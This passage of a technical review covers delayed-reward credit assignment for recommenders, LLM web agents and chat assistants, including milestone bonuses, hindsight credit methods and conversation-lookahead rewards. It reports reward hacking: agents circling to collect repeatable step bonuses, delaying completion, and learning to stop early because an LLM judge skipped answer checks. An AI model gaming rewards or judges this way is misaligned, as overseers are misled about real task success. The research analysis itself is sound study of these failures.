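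People can also choose things they wouldn't want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users with such inconsistent preferences. These users can get little from long sessions, and a platform can steadily raise their engagement until they quit "cold turkey". A bonus for return visits would reflect the quitting if its window were long enough, but it would miss the problem in users who keep returning out of habit.

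Content creators also respond to the recommender. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators compete for engagement by adding tricks that attract clicks. If all users have the same tastes, creators add tricks until users get no benefit, which can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. With two kinds of users, engagement-based ranking can be better or worse than random recommendations.

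One response is to ask users directly. Meta explains in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that models trained only on watch time and engagement tend to miss people's true interests, so it added survey answers about how well videos matched those interests. One of Meta's aims was still to bring people back to the app more often.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users about return visits even more directly. They asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers predicted whether people returned the next day better than clicks, likes and two other survey questions did. In a 14-day A/B test, a ranking model that used predicted answers improved retention, engagement and measures of content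 quality.

Another question was whether the video had been worth the user's time. Average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63 across users and types of content, but only 0.51 for topics such as celebrities, technology and fashion, so wanting more of something is different from finding it worthwhile. A company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits will tend to choose the one about wanting more.

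In *Long Term User Value* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends relying on the preferences people state through a platform's controls and settings, where these exist. The institute considers these stated preferences the most robust guide to long-term value, but only a fraction of users use the controls. For everyone else, it suggests looking at the accounts they choose to follow.

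## Milestone rewards and after-the-fact credit for language-model agents

A language-model agent that browses websites or runs searches often finishes within minutes, so its designer doesn't have to wait two months for the outcome, as Spotify did. But the agent usually gets a single undiscounted reward for success or failure after dozens of steps, so the main difficulty is telling which steps deserve credit.

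*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure. An agent had to find the Pennsylvania filming location of *The Chair* by identifying a college on Wikipedia and then looking it up on a map. At its third step, it opened the page for a 2007 film with the same title, which led it away from the answer. An ideal training signal would penalise that step but not the sound ones.

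### The same credit for every step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, does nothing of the kind. The model attempts each task several times, and every step of attempt $i$ gets the same credit:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the attempt's final reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.433. Every step of a successful attempt gets +1.73 and every step of a failed attempt gets −0.58, whether or not the step helped. If all eight fail, every step gets zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

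This is correct on average. Suppose the agent closes a cookie notice in half its attempts, and closing it has no effect on the result. Over many attempts, the rewards and penalties for closing the notice cancel out. But in any one attempt, the step gets +1.73 or −0.58 even though it made no difference, and an attempt with dozens of steps contains dozens of such errors.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why longer tasks make this worse. Subtracting an average reduces noise if the average fits the agent's present situation, but GRPO always subtracts the average for the start of the task. Suppose the chance of success is 25% at the start, 80% after a good search and 5% after a bad one. The added noise is proportional to the squared gap between the average GRPO subtracts and the average for the present situation. After the good search, the squared gap is $0.55^2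 = 0.30$, while the variance of the result is only $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. After the bad search, the squared gap is 0.04, but it would be only 0.0025 if GRPO subtracted nothing.

In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that this mismatch could worsen as they allowed more turns. GRPO training was unstable, with sudden collapses in reward. PPO, which learns a separate value estimate for each state, was stable but slow because those estimates need a long warm-up before they become useful.

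### Milestones for a web agent

One remedy is to reward the agent for progress along the way. Wang, Gooding and colleagues first sorted failed attempts on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on shopping sites, maps, a forum and similar websites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in 48% of its attempts, usually by repeating itself. They reasoned that such an agent needs a signal partway through the task, and built a training method called MiRA to provide one.

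Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a short list of milestones for each task. For "check my to-dos on GitLab and open the first one", the milestones are logging in, going to the to-do page, reviewing the list and opening the first item. The same model then checks recorded attempts to see when the agent reached each milestone. Progress rises linearly between milestones, so if an agent reaches the first of three milestones at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress at step 3 is 0.5.

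The last stretch always runs to the end of the attempt. If the agent reaches the third milestone at step 6 but takes until step 9 to verify its work and exit, progress reaches 1 only at step 9, so the agent still has something to gain from finishing properly.

A second network $P$ learns to predict progress from the page and the agent's past actions. During training, each step earns a foresight bonus of

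$$\alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

where $\alpha$ is the bonus's weight. Because the agent loses the bonus when its predicted progress falls, it can't profit from going back and forth as the bicycle did.

The milestones are a fairly good proxy for success. In pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had completed the larger share of milestones about 84% of the time. But 21% of the attempts that completed every milestone still failed, and 40% of the successful attempts had skipped at least one. Wang, Gooding and colleagues measured this on attempts by an agent that had trained with MiRA, which makes the check more convincing because training can weaken the correlation between milestones and success.

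The base model was Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. After learning from demonstrations, it solved 30.9% of the tasks, and all the reinforcement learning methods started from this version. WebRL, an earlier method that gives the agent new tasks based on its failures, raised the success rate to 35.1%. MiRA reached 43.0%, solving about 13 more of the 165 tasks than WebRL. Without the milestone bonus, MiRA levelled off at about 35%, so the bonus accounts for nearly all of its lead over WebRL.

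When each agent had eight tries per task, MiRA still led the version without milestones by 7.5 percentage points, so the bonus seems to have helped the agent solve additional tasks, not only solve the same ones more reliably. The gains varied by website. On GitLab, MiRA's success rate was 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for WebRL, but both methods scored 30.8% on map tasks.

The checklist also helps without any training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used one to monitor its own progress during a task, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. So agents fail partly because they lose track of where they are in a task, which is a different problem from not having learned which steps matter.

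### Giving up the guarantee

MiRA's bonus looks potential-based, but it has no discount factor, and the agent keeps credit for whatever progress it has made when the attempt ends. Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that, like other practical methods, theirs relaxes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, to get a signal that is easier to learn from. But they later argue that the bonus doesn't bias the agent away from completing the task, because the network that estimates values learns only from final success.

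That separation actually stops the bonus from cancelling. With a true potential-based bonus, the value estimates include the later bonuses and so offset the present one. MiRA's value network $V$ never learns about the bonuses. Leaving out discounting, the part of a step's credit that looks one step ahead is

$$r + V(s') - V(s) + \alpha\,[P(s') - P(s)]$$

and the last term stays. This part of the credit favours actions with a high $V(s') + \alpha P(s')$, which isn't the same as a high chance of success.

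Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. One action leads to a state with a 60% chance of success and progress of 1/3, and another leads to a state with a 50% chance and progress of 2/3. The first action is better for the task, but it scores $0.6 + 0.167 = 0.767$, while the second scores $0.5 + 0.333 = 0.833$. An agent that finds an unusual shortcut could face this choice. The other part of MiRA's credit uses the total reward from the whole attempt, and there too an agent that fails after reaching two of three milestones keeps two thirds of the bonus.

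The tests used the benchmark's own rules for success, so the improvement to 43.0% is real progress on the task and not just a higher bonus. Giving up the guarantee was evidently worthwhile here, but in other settings that depends on how good the milestones are.

### Bonuses that made things worse

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested many bonuses of varying quality in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward functions as code, then used PPO to train small agents on them. The agents moved around grid worlds with keys, doors and lava, or controlled simulated robots. They weren't language models, but the problem was similar because there was a reward at the end and a language model proposed rewards for the steps before it.

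The table gives success rates in four of the grid worlds. For the revised version, the language model received the results of short training runs and a list of common mistakes, and could rewrite its function up to three times.

| Task | No bonus | First draft | Revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
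| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the first two tasks, the agent has to find a key and open a door, which it seldom does without a bonus. In LavaGap and FourRooms, it only has to navigate to the goal, and every bonus, including the human-written ones, lowered the average success rate.

The most damaging mistake was a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly. One reward function for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps would earn as much as reaching the goal if the goal's reward is 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

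Wang, Tang and colleagues also point out that a bonus for every step can encourage an agent to delay finishing. Suppose the agent is next to the goal and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the value they used. Finishing now gives a reward of 1. Collecting one more bonus of 0.02 and then finishing gives $0.02 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.01$. The same is true at every later step, so the agent never finishes. Any bonus above 0.01 per step, just 1% of the final reward, has this effect. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, though it can still change which route the agent prefers.

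Other functions failed because the language model made errors about the environment, such as mixing up the codes for the agent's actions. Describing the environment fully in the prompt eliminated the detectable errors of this kind.

Success depended heavily on which function the language model happened to write. In a DoorKey test of five functions with five random seeds each, the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%). Revision helped mainly by replacing bad functions, and part of the benefit came from the list of mistakes. When the language model had the same list and a full description of the environment for its first draft, revision gave no statistically clear improvement in any of six comparisons.

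The automatic check for reward hacking was unreliable. The system warned the language model whenever an agent's average reward was above 0.5 and its success rate was below 20%. This would catch the agent that walked in circles, but it also flagged agents that were making real but slow progress. Removing the check raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% in a test with only three seeds. For simulated running robots, which have no defined point of success, the warning appeared every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

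MiRA avoids the worst of these errors because it rewards changes in the agent's progress and because Wang, Gooding and colleagues checked the milestones against real success. A designer who skips that check could easily create a bonus like LavaGap's, which seemed sensible but did harm.

### Working backwards from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to assign credit without adding a bonus. The method compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it looks once the outcome is known. If the agent chose a link in 20% of all its attempts but in 60% of its successful ones, choosing it probably helped.

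Let $h(a \mid s, y)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached outcome $y$. With $\pi$ as the agent's policy, Bayes' rule gives

$$h(a \mid s, y) = \frac{P(y \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

and dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

The left side works backwards from the outcome, and the right side is the factor by which the action changed the outcome's probability. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to that probability.

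Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task that starts with a choice between two links:

| Link | Attempts | Successes | Share of all attempts | Share of successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The overall success rate is 0.2. Multiplying it by the ratios gives 0.6 for link A and 0.1 for link B, which are their true success rates. The credit for a choice is its success rate minus the overall rate, so A gets +0.4 and B gets −0.1. Closing the cookie notice, which is equally common in successes and failures, has a ratio of 1 and gets zero credit.

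GRPO's average credit for link B is the same, if we leave out the division by $\sigma$. Eight attempts get $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ each and 72 get −0.2 each, which averages −0.1. The exact hindsight method is therefore another way to estimate the quantity that GRPO already estimates. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove this in general. Their formula for the Q-value multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the state in which the agent received it:

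$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, r_k\right]$$

The average includes all the agent's attempts from state $s$, even those that began with an action other than $a$. A success through link B therefore also provides information about link A, which ordinary methods would not use.

The formula gives the ordinary Q-value, and using it for training gives the ordinary policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy to raise the expected return. The objective stays the same, including the discount factor. In take-or-wait at $\gamma = 0.5$, suppose the agent waits half the time. It must have waited in every attempt that earns the 2, so the ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$. The average discounted reward from waiting, over all attempts, is $0.5 \times 0.0625 = 0.03125$. Multiplying this by the ratio gives 0.0625, which is less than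 1, so the agent still takes the 1.

The method removes the assumption that recent actions deserve the most credit. The ratio for an early choice can be as large as for a late one. In a small test by Harutyunyan and colleagues, the first choice determined the final result, but the agent first passed through a series of states that all looked the same and paid random rewards. Hindsight credit based on the final state handled the random rewards best.

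Another version of the method looks back from the total return instead of from the state. It did about as well as ordinary training in that test, because the random rewards were part of the return. But in a different task where the researchers hid the state, the return-based version still helped and the state-based one didn't. Looking back from an outcome helps only if the outcome contains information about the choice.

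Both this method and RUDDER, the redistribution method from the start of this report, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. RUDDER works forwards from predictions of the return. In the example, it would predict 0.2 before the choice, 0.6 after link A and 0.1 after link B, so choosing A would earn +0.4 and choosing B would earn −0.1, the same as before. With perfect models the two approaches agree. In practice, the choice between them depends on whether it is easier to predict returns or to guess past actions.

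### Why the exact ratio is noisy

An agent choosing between two links repeats each choice many times, but a language model seldom writes exactly the same sentence twice, so each of its actions may appear in only one attempt.

In the group of eight attempts with two successes, an action from one of the successes appears in 1/8 of all attempts and 1/2 of the successes, so its measured ratio is 4 and its credit is $(4 - 1) \times 0.25 = 0.75$. An action from a failed attempt has a ratio of 0 and a credit of −0.25. Counting actions as they occur therefore again gives every step in an attempt the same credit, which is exactly what GRPO assigns before it divides by $\sigma$.

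Jiang and colleagues make the same point more generally. Methods that rely on whole-attempt results in effect compare how often each exact wording of an action appears among successes with how often it appears overall. The true ratio of these frequencies averages 1, but its variance can be arbitrarily large when some actions are rare overall but common among successes. In a task that either succeeds or fails, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the success rate. That limit is 5 at a success rate of 20% and 100 at 1%, so the estimates can be noisiest where successes are rare and the agent most needs guidance.

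The return-based version can be even more fragile because it divides by $h$. Its credit for a successful attempt is $1 - \pi/h$, which for link B is $1 - 0.8/0.4 = -1$. If the agent has seen few successes and underestimates $h$ as 0.05, the credit becomes −15.

A useful estimate therefore has to combine evidence from steps that aren't identical. Three papers from 2026 do this differently, and each method can bring back some bias.

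### A model that judges its own steps

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model's general knowledge to assign credit to each step. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful outcome and measures the probability it then assigns to each action it took. This only requires scoring existing text, which took about 8% of the training time. HCAPO adds this step-level credit to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt.

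The exact ratio is this probability divided by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight score of all the steps in the attempt, which can reverse the ranking of the steps. Suppose an attempt has two steps. One is routine, and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 with or without the outcome, so its exact ratio is 1. The other is an unusual but decisive search, whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40 once the model is shown the outcome, so its exact ratio is 4. The average hindsight score is 0.675, so HCAPO's ratio is 1.41 for the routine step and 0.59 for the decisive one, unless its limits on extreme values change them.

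The model's own scoring can also introduce bias. If it overestimates how much a step contributes to success, training will reinforce that step. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may score steps poorly, and that text containing the future outcome is unlike what the model normally processes. To keep poor scoring from penalizing useful steps, they remove negative hindsight credit from successful attempts, but this also removes the penalty for useless steps in those attempts.

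The ratio has no effect in failed attempts, because HCAPO multiplies it by a final reward of zero. The ratio therefore couldn't distinguish the wrong link in the search for *The Chair* from the steps around it.

HCAPO still did much better than GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, it raised success from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. But GiGPO, which compares the results of different actions from the same state and uses no hindsight, reached 90.8% and 72.8%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from crediting individual steps in any reasonable way.

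HCAPO's agents also needed fewer steps on WebShop, averaging about 5.8 against 7.8 with GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the removal of redundant actions, which they define as actions with a low hindsight score. Because training favours high scores, a fall in the number of low-scoring actions proves little. The lower step count is better evidence that the agents dropped redundant actions, though the method's discount on the final reward may also have reduced it.

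### Merging states and grouping meanings

*GraphHCA*, by Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), avoids asking the model anything. If each action always leads to the same next state, the chance of success after an action is just the chance of success from that next state. Writing $\Phi(s)$ for the chance of success from state $s$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

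For link A, the ratio is $0.6/0.2 = 3$, as before. Its logarithm is $\log\Phi(s') - \log\Phi(s)$, a difference between the scores of two states, which has the form of an undiscounted potential-based bonus. So hindsight credit and milestone rewards both credit a step for moving the agent to a better state. MiRA's scores come from a list of milestones, and GraphHCA's come from how often the agent succeeded from each state.

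GraphHCA estimates those chances by merging identical states from eight attempts into one graph and working backwards from where the attempts ended. A good step in a failed attempt can get credit if another attempt passed through the same state and succeeded. The calculation takes less than 0.1% of the training time.

Merging assumes that the chance of success depends only on what the environment looks like. In the search for *The Chair*, an agent that has found the college's name sees the same map page as one that hasn't, but their chances of success are very different. If a state occurs only once in the group, as could often happen on the open web, its step-level credit is zero and only GRPO's credit remains.

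GraphHCA also multiplies the estimated chance of success by 0.95 for each step back from the goal, so that detours lower the score. This discount isn't part of the task, and it can make the step-level credit short-sighted. A route that always succeeds in 20 steps scores $0.95^{20} = 0.36$, while one that succeeds half the time in 5 steps scores $0.5 \times 0.95^5 = 0.39$, so the step-level credit favours the less reliable route. GRPO's part of the credit still counts every success equally, which should reduce this bias.

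In hindsight policy optimisation (HPO), a method from Jiang and colleagues, a small language model turns each step and its context into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings have similar numbers. HPO then looks for the scoring rule that best separates steps in successful attempts from steps in general, while giving similar steps similar scores. This constraint on similar steps limits the variance to a quarter of the squared distance between the two most different steps, however rare any action is.

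Giving similar steps similar credit introduces bias when their effects differ. For example, opening the page for *The Chair* (the film) is nearly the same in meaning as opening the one for *The Chair* (the series), but the task depends on which page the agent opens.

HPO can take its examples of success from the current attempts or from a fixed collection that the untrained model produced earlier. The fixed collection provides a signal even when every current attempt fails. In one test, Jiang and colleagues removed the final reward and trained a model only on the scores from this collection. It did only slightly worse than with the reward, which is encouraging for tasks where checking results takes a lot of work. But a model trained this way is rewarded for resembling past successes, which is a proxy for the original objective and no longer an estimate of it.

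The table compares results for the 7-billion-parameter models. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions by searching, and TextCraft is a text game about making objects.

| Method | Test | GRPO | Best rival without hindsight | Hindsight method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% (GiGPO) | 91.4% |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 73.4% | 94.1% (GraphGPO) | 96.9% |
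| GraphHCA | WebShop | 75.4% | 82.0% (GiGPO, GraphGPO) | 82.4% |
| HPO | SearchQA | 39.5% | 40.5% (PPO) | 44.1% |
| HPO | TextCraft | 87.0% | 89.0% (PPO) | 93.0% |

GraphGPO scores each step by how much it shortens the shortest known path to success. GraphHCA uses the average result from each state instead of the best one. When Zhu and colleagues switched GraphHCA to the best result, its success rate on ALFWorld with a smaller model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%.

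Comparisons between papers are less reliable. GRPO scored 66.1% on WebShop in one paper and 75.4% in another, with the same base model. The second score is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. Zhu and colleagues give exactly the same figures for HCAPO as Tan and colleagues had published, so GraphHCA's lead over HCAPO may partly reflect a different set-up.

### What each approach can repair

Milestone rewards and after-the-fact credit both address lost credit. Milestones can also help with exploration, because an agent that has never succeeded can still earn a bonus for getting halfway. The exact hindsight method, by contrast, needs at least one success. But Wang, Gooding and colleagues note that an agent that can't reach even the first milestone gets no useful signal.

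Milestone rewards and hindsight credit differ more when the objective itself is the problem. Exact hindsight credit, like reward redistribution, can't fix an objective that covers too short a period or an outcome that is measured too early. A milestone reward arrives immediately, so it can make up for a low discount factor. A designer can also reward a step that the final reward leaves out, such as checking an order before sending it. Both corrections depend on the designer choosing the right milestones and weighting them correctly.

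The final reward may itself be wrong. In MiRA's training, a language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Wang, Gooding and colleagues report that it often checked only whether the agent had reached the right page and didn't verify the answer. After training, the agent got stuck in about 21% of cases, down from 33%, but it stopped with a wrong result in about 31%. They saw a similar tendency in all the trained agents and attribute it partly to the judge and partly to the large reward for stopping successfully.

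Hindsight credit would make such an agent learn the judge's mistake more efficiently. Suppose an agent on the right page stops at once in half its attempts and checks its answer in the other half. The judge approves 80% of the attempts that stop at once, though only 40% of them have the right answer. It approves 60% of the attempts that include a check, because the agent sometimes wanders off, and all the approved ones are right. Dividing each approval rate by the overall rate of 70% gives a ratio of $0.8/0.7 = 1.14$ for stopping at once and 0.86 for checking. With an accurate judge, the ratios would be 0.8 and 1.2. GRPO would also teach the agent to skip the check, but with more noise.

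A milestone for checking the answer could counteract this if it is worth more than the 20 points of approval the agent loses by checking. With four milestones and a weight of 0.5, each is worth 0.125, which is too little. A weight of 1 raises this to 0.25, which is enough, but also doubles the influence of the other three milestones, whether or not they are good. The correction also requires a progress checker that doesn't share the judge's blind spot. MiRA uses different models for the two jobs, but it derives its milestone signals from attempts that the judge approved.

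Wang, Gooding and colleagues suggest that future versions could phase out the milestones during training, so that the finished agent relies on the task's own reward. This would remove any distortion the milestones introduced, but also any correction they made to a flawed final reward.

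## Chat replies scored by the conversation that follows

A web agent starts with a stated task, but a chat assistant often has to find out what the user wants. Developers commonly train assistants on ratings of single replies. This is another case of early measurement, because raters score each reply before they can see how it affects the rest of the conversation.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this is why language models so often guess what the user means. A clarifying question leaves the request unanswered, while a full answer looks complete even if it rests on a wrong assumption. When a question about "football" could have meant either of two sports, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one.

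Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and satisfying the user scores 1. Reading a draft subtracts 0.2, and a short exchange (a question and its answer, or a correction) subtracts 0.05. Asking first scores $1 - 0.05 - 0.2 = 0.75$. Answering at once scores $1 - 0.2 - 0.5 \times (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.675$, because half the time the user has to correct the assistant and read a second draft. But a rater who stops after the first reply would score the draft at $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ and the question at $-0.05$.

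With these numbers, asking a question is better only when a guess would be wrong more than a fifth of the time. If the assistant's guess is right 90% of the time, answering at once is better and is worth 0.775.

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the effect of scoring a reply by the exchange that follows it. They trained three small models to choose among clarifying questions, and changed only how they scored the candidates. One score came from a reward model built on 3.8 million single-reply preferences. For the other, simulated users with different intended answers replied to the question, and the model then answered each of them. The score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The three models' accuracy (an F1 score out of 100) was 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 with the single-reply scores, and 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 with the scores based on later outcomes.

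Learning when to ask was harder. In a version that could either ask or answer, one model's choices agreed with human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with the 52.1% expected from choosing at random with the same proportion of questions.

### Playing the conversation forward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer conversations about writing, coding and mathematics. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. After each candidate reply, the two models continue the conversation for up to $w$ more turns. The training system scores the whole conversation, repeats the simulation, and gives the reply the average score:

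$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[R^*(t_{1:j}, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply in turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including that reply, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The conversation's score has three parts:

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + E$$

$S$ measures success at the task, $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $E$ is another language model's rating of engagement, from 0 to 1. For coding and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens lower the score by 0.5. If two of three continuations after a question solve a maths problem, and each has 800 tokens and an engagement rating of 0.8, the question's score is $0.667 - 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.067$.

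This is a hindsight reward based on simulated outcomes, and it replaces the ordinary reward instead of adding to it. If the simulation ran to the end of the conversation, the reward would be an estimate of the reply's Q-value.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never asked for. Reply B asks about such choices first. A judge of helpfulness prefers A. Both replies score zero for task success when measured immediately, since A's code is wrong and B has none. When the simulation runs two or three turns ahead, B scores much higher because the user's answers lead to correct code.

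### What the longer view added

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions. They measured success in writing by similarity to a target article (BLEU), in coding by tests passed, and in mathematics by correct answers. The table gives results for the version that learned from pairs of better and worse replies it generated during training.

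| Model | Writing | Coding | Mathematics | Interactivity (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Task success improved over the prompted model by an average of about 18.5% in relative terms, but the absolute gains were only 1.8 to 4 percentage points. In mathematics, 4 points is eight of the 200 problems, which could be chance. However, the trained model succeeded more often in all three tasks and used fewer tokens in each.

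To isolate the effect of looking ahead, Wu and colleagues trained versions on the writing task with the same three-part score but different windows ($w$), the number of later turns included in the scoring. With $w = 0$, the system scored the conversation as soon as the assistant replied. Compared with that version, windows of 1 to 3 turns gave better articles, shorter conversations and higher interactivity, and longer windows generally did better. They chose $w = 2$ to balance benefit and cost.

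In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with CollabLLM, the untrained model or the prompted model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 56.9% of CollabLLM users gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users. CollabLLM users also spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so CollabLLM users probably saved time because their exchanges were quicker, not because they had fewer of them.

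One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another complained that the prompted model kept repeating its questions. CollabLLM also sometimes asked for information the user had already given.

### Which turn earned the score

Scoring a whole conversation doesn't show which replies made it succeed. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a method called ITPO, which assigns credit to individual conversational turns, as the hindsight methods did for tool-using steps.

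ITPO trains a second copy of the language model as a credit model. Each token scores

$$r = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the credit model's probability for the token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts the credit model until the total over a conversation predicts the final outcome. Single-token scores fluctuate a lot during training, so ITPO adds them up within each turn.

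Like RUDDER, a normalised version redistributes the actual outcome among the turns, with each turn's share proportional to $\exp(\text{turn score}/0.4)$. If a conversation ends with an outcome of 0.8 and its three turns score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, they receive about 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17.

The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO, which compares each conversation with others from the same starting prompt.

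| How turns get credit | Maths tutoring | Writing | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| whole outcome to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| random split | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| split by a language-model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| separate score for each token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| normalised ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

In writing and diagnosis, most of the improvement came simply from training on the final outcome, and better credit assignment added 4 to 7 points. When three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, normalised ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 16 expected by chance.

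With RLOO, the normalised formula may discourage asking questions before answering, because each turn receives only its own share of the final score. Suppose answering at once ends the conversation with a score of 0.5, while asking first raises the final score to 0.8. If the question and the later answer split the credit equally, the question receives 0.4, less than the 0.5 for answering at once. It receives more than 0.5 only if it gets over 62.5% of the credit. However, the random split did about as well as giving every turn the whole outcome, so the effect may be small in practice.

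### Adding lookahead to the value of a question

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, combine a reward for what a question reveals immediately with a reward for what it leads to later in the conversation. They took 4,930 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information to make two versions. The task is unclear in both, and one also lacks most of the details. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in at most 11% of cases.

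Their training method, DialogGRPO, builds a graph of possible conversations in advance. At each point, a stronger model proposes several questions, a simulated user answers, and the system records which missing facts each answer reveals. A question $e$ that reveals at least one new fact earns

$$R(e) = Q(e) + \alpha \min(n_e, n_{\max})$$

where $n_e$ is the number of new facts, $n_{\max}$ limits how many count, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the immediate reward. The lookahead value $Q(e)$ is the average result of several paths through the rest of the graph. Each result is an F1 score for how well the facts recovered by the end cover what the user wanted, minus a small cost per turn.

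$Q(e)$ already reflects the facts known at the end, so the immediate term partly counts them twice. Suppose one question reveals two facts and leads to an average result of 0.60, while another reveals one fact and leads to 0.72. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the second question scores higher, 0.82 to 0.80. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the first scores higher, 0.90 to 0.87, even though it leads to a worse result.

Removing each term in turn isolates its effect on the trained model, Qwen3.5-27B. Coverage measures how well the final answer reflects what the user wanted.

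| Training | Coverage, task unclear | Facts per question | Coverage, details missing too | Facts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| immediate reward only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| lookahead only | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| both | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Without lookahead, the model still recovered nearly as many facts per question, but its final answers were worse. Zhang, Bao and colleagues suggest it became "myopic", preferring questions that revealed something immediately over those that led to better answers. Even so, the immediate reward alone produced 60% of the full gain in coverage in the first case and 76% in the second.

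The fully trained model asked questions in response to 88% to 91% of the vague requests but only 5.2% of the complete ones. Prompting the untrained model to ask questions raised its rate to 42.8% on complete requests, which needed no clarification.

The released CollabLLM model asked questions about only 3% to 4% of the vague requests. DialogGRPO, trained on the same base model, asked about 77% to 82%, but it had the advantage of training on the same kind of request. When only the task was unclear, DialogGRPO's coverage was 0.61 and CollabLLM's was 0.59, so the extra questions improved coverage only slightly.

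### Real users are less helpful

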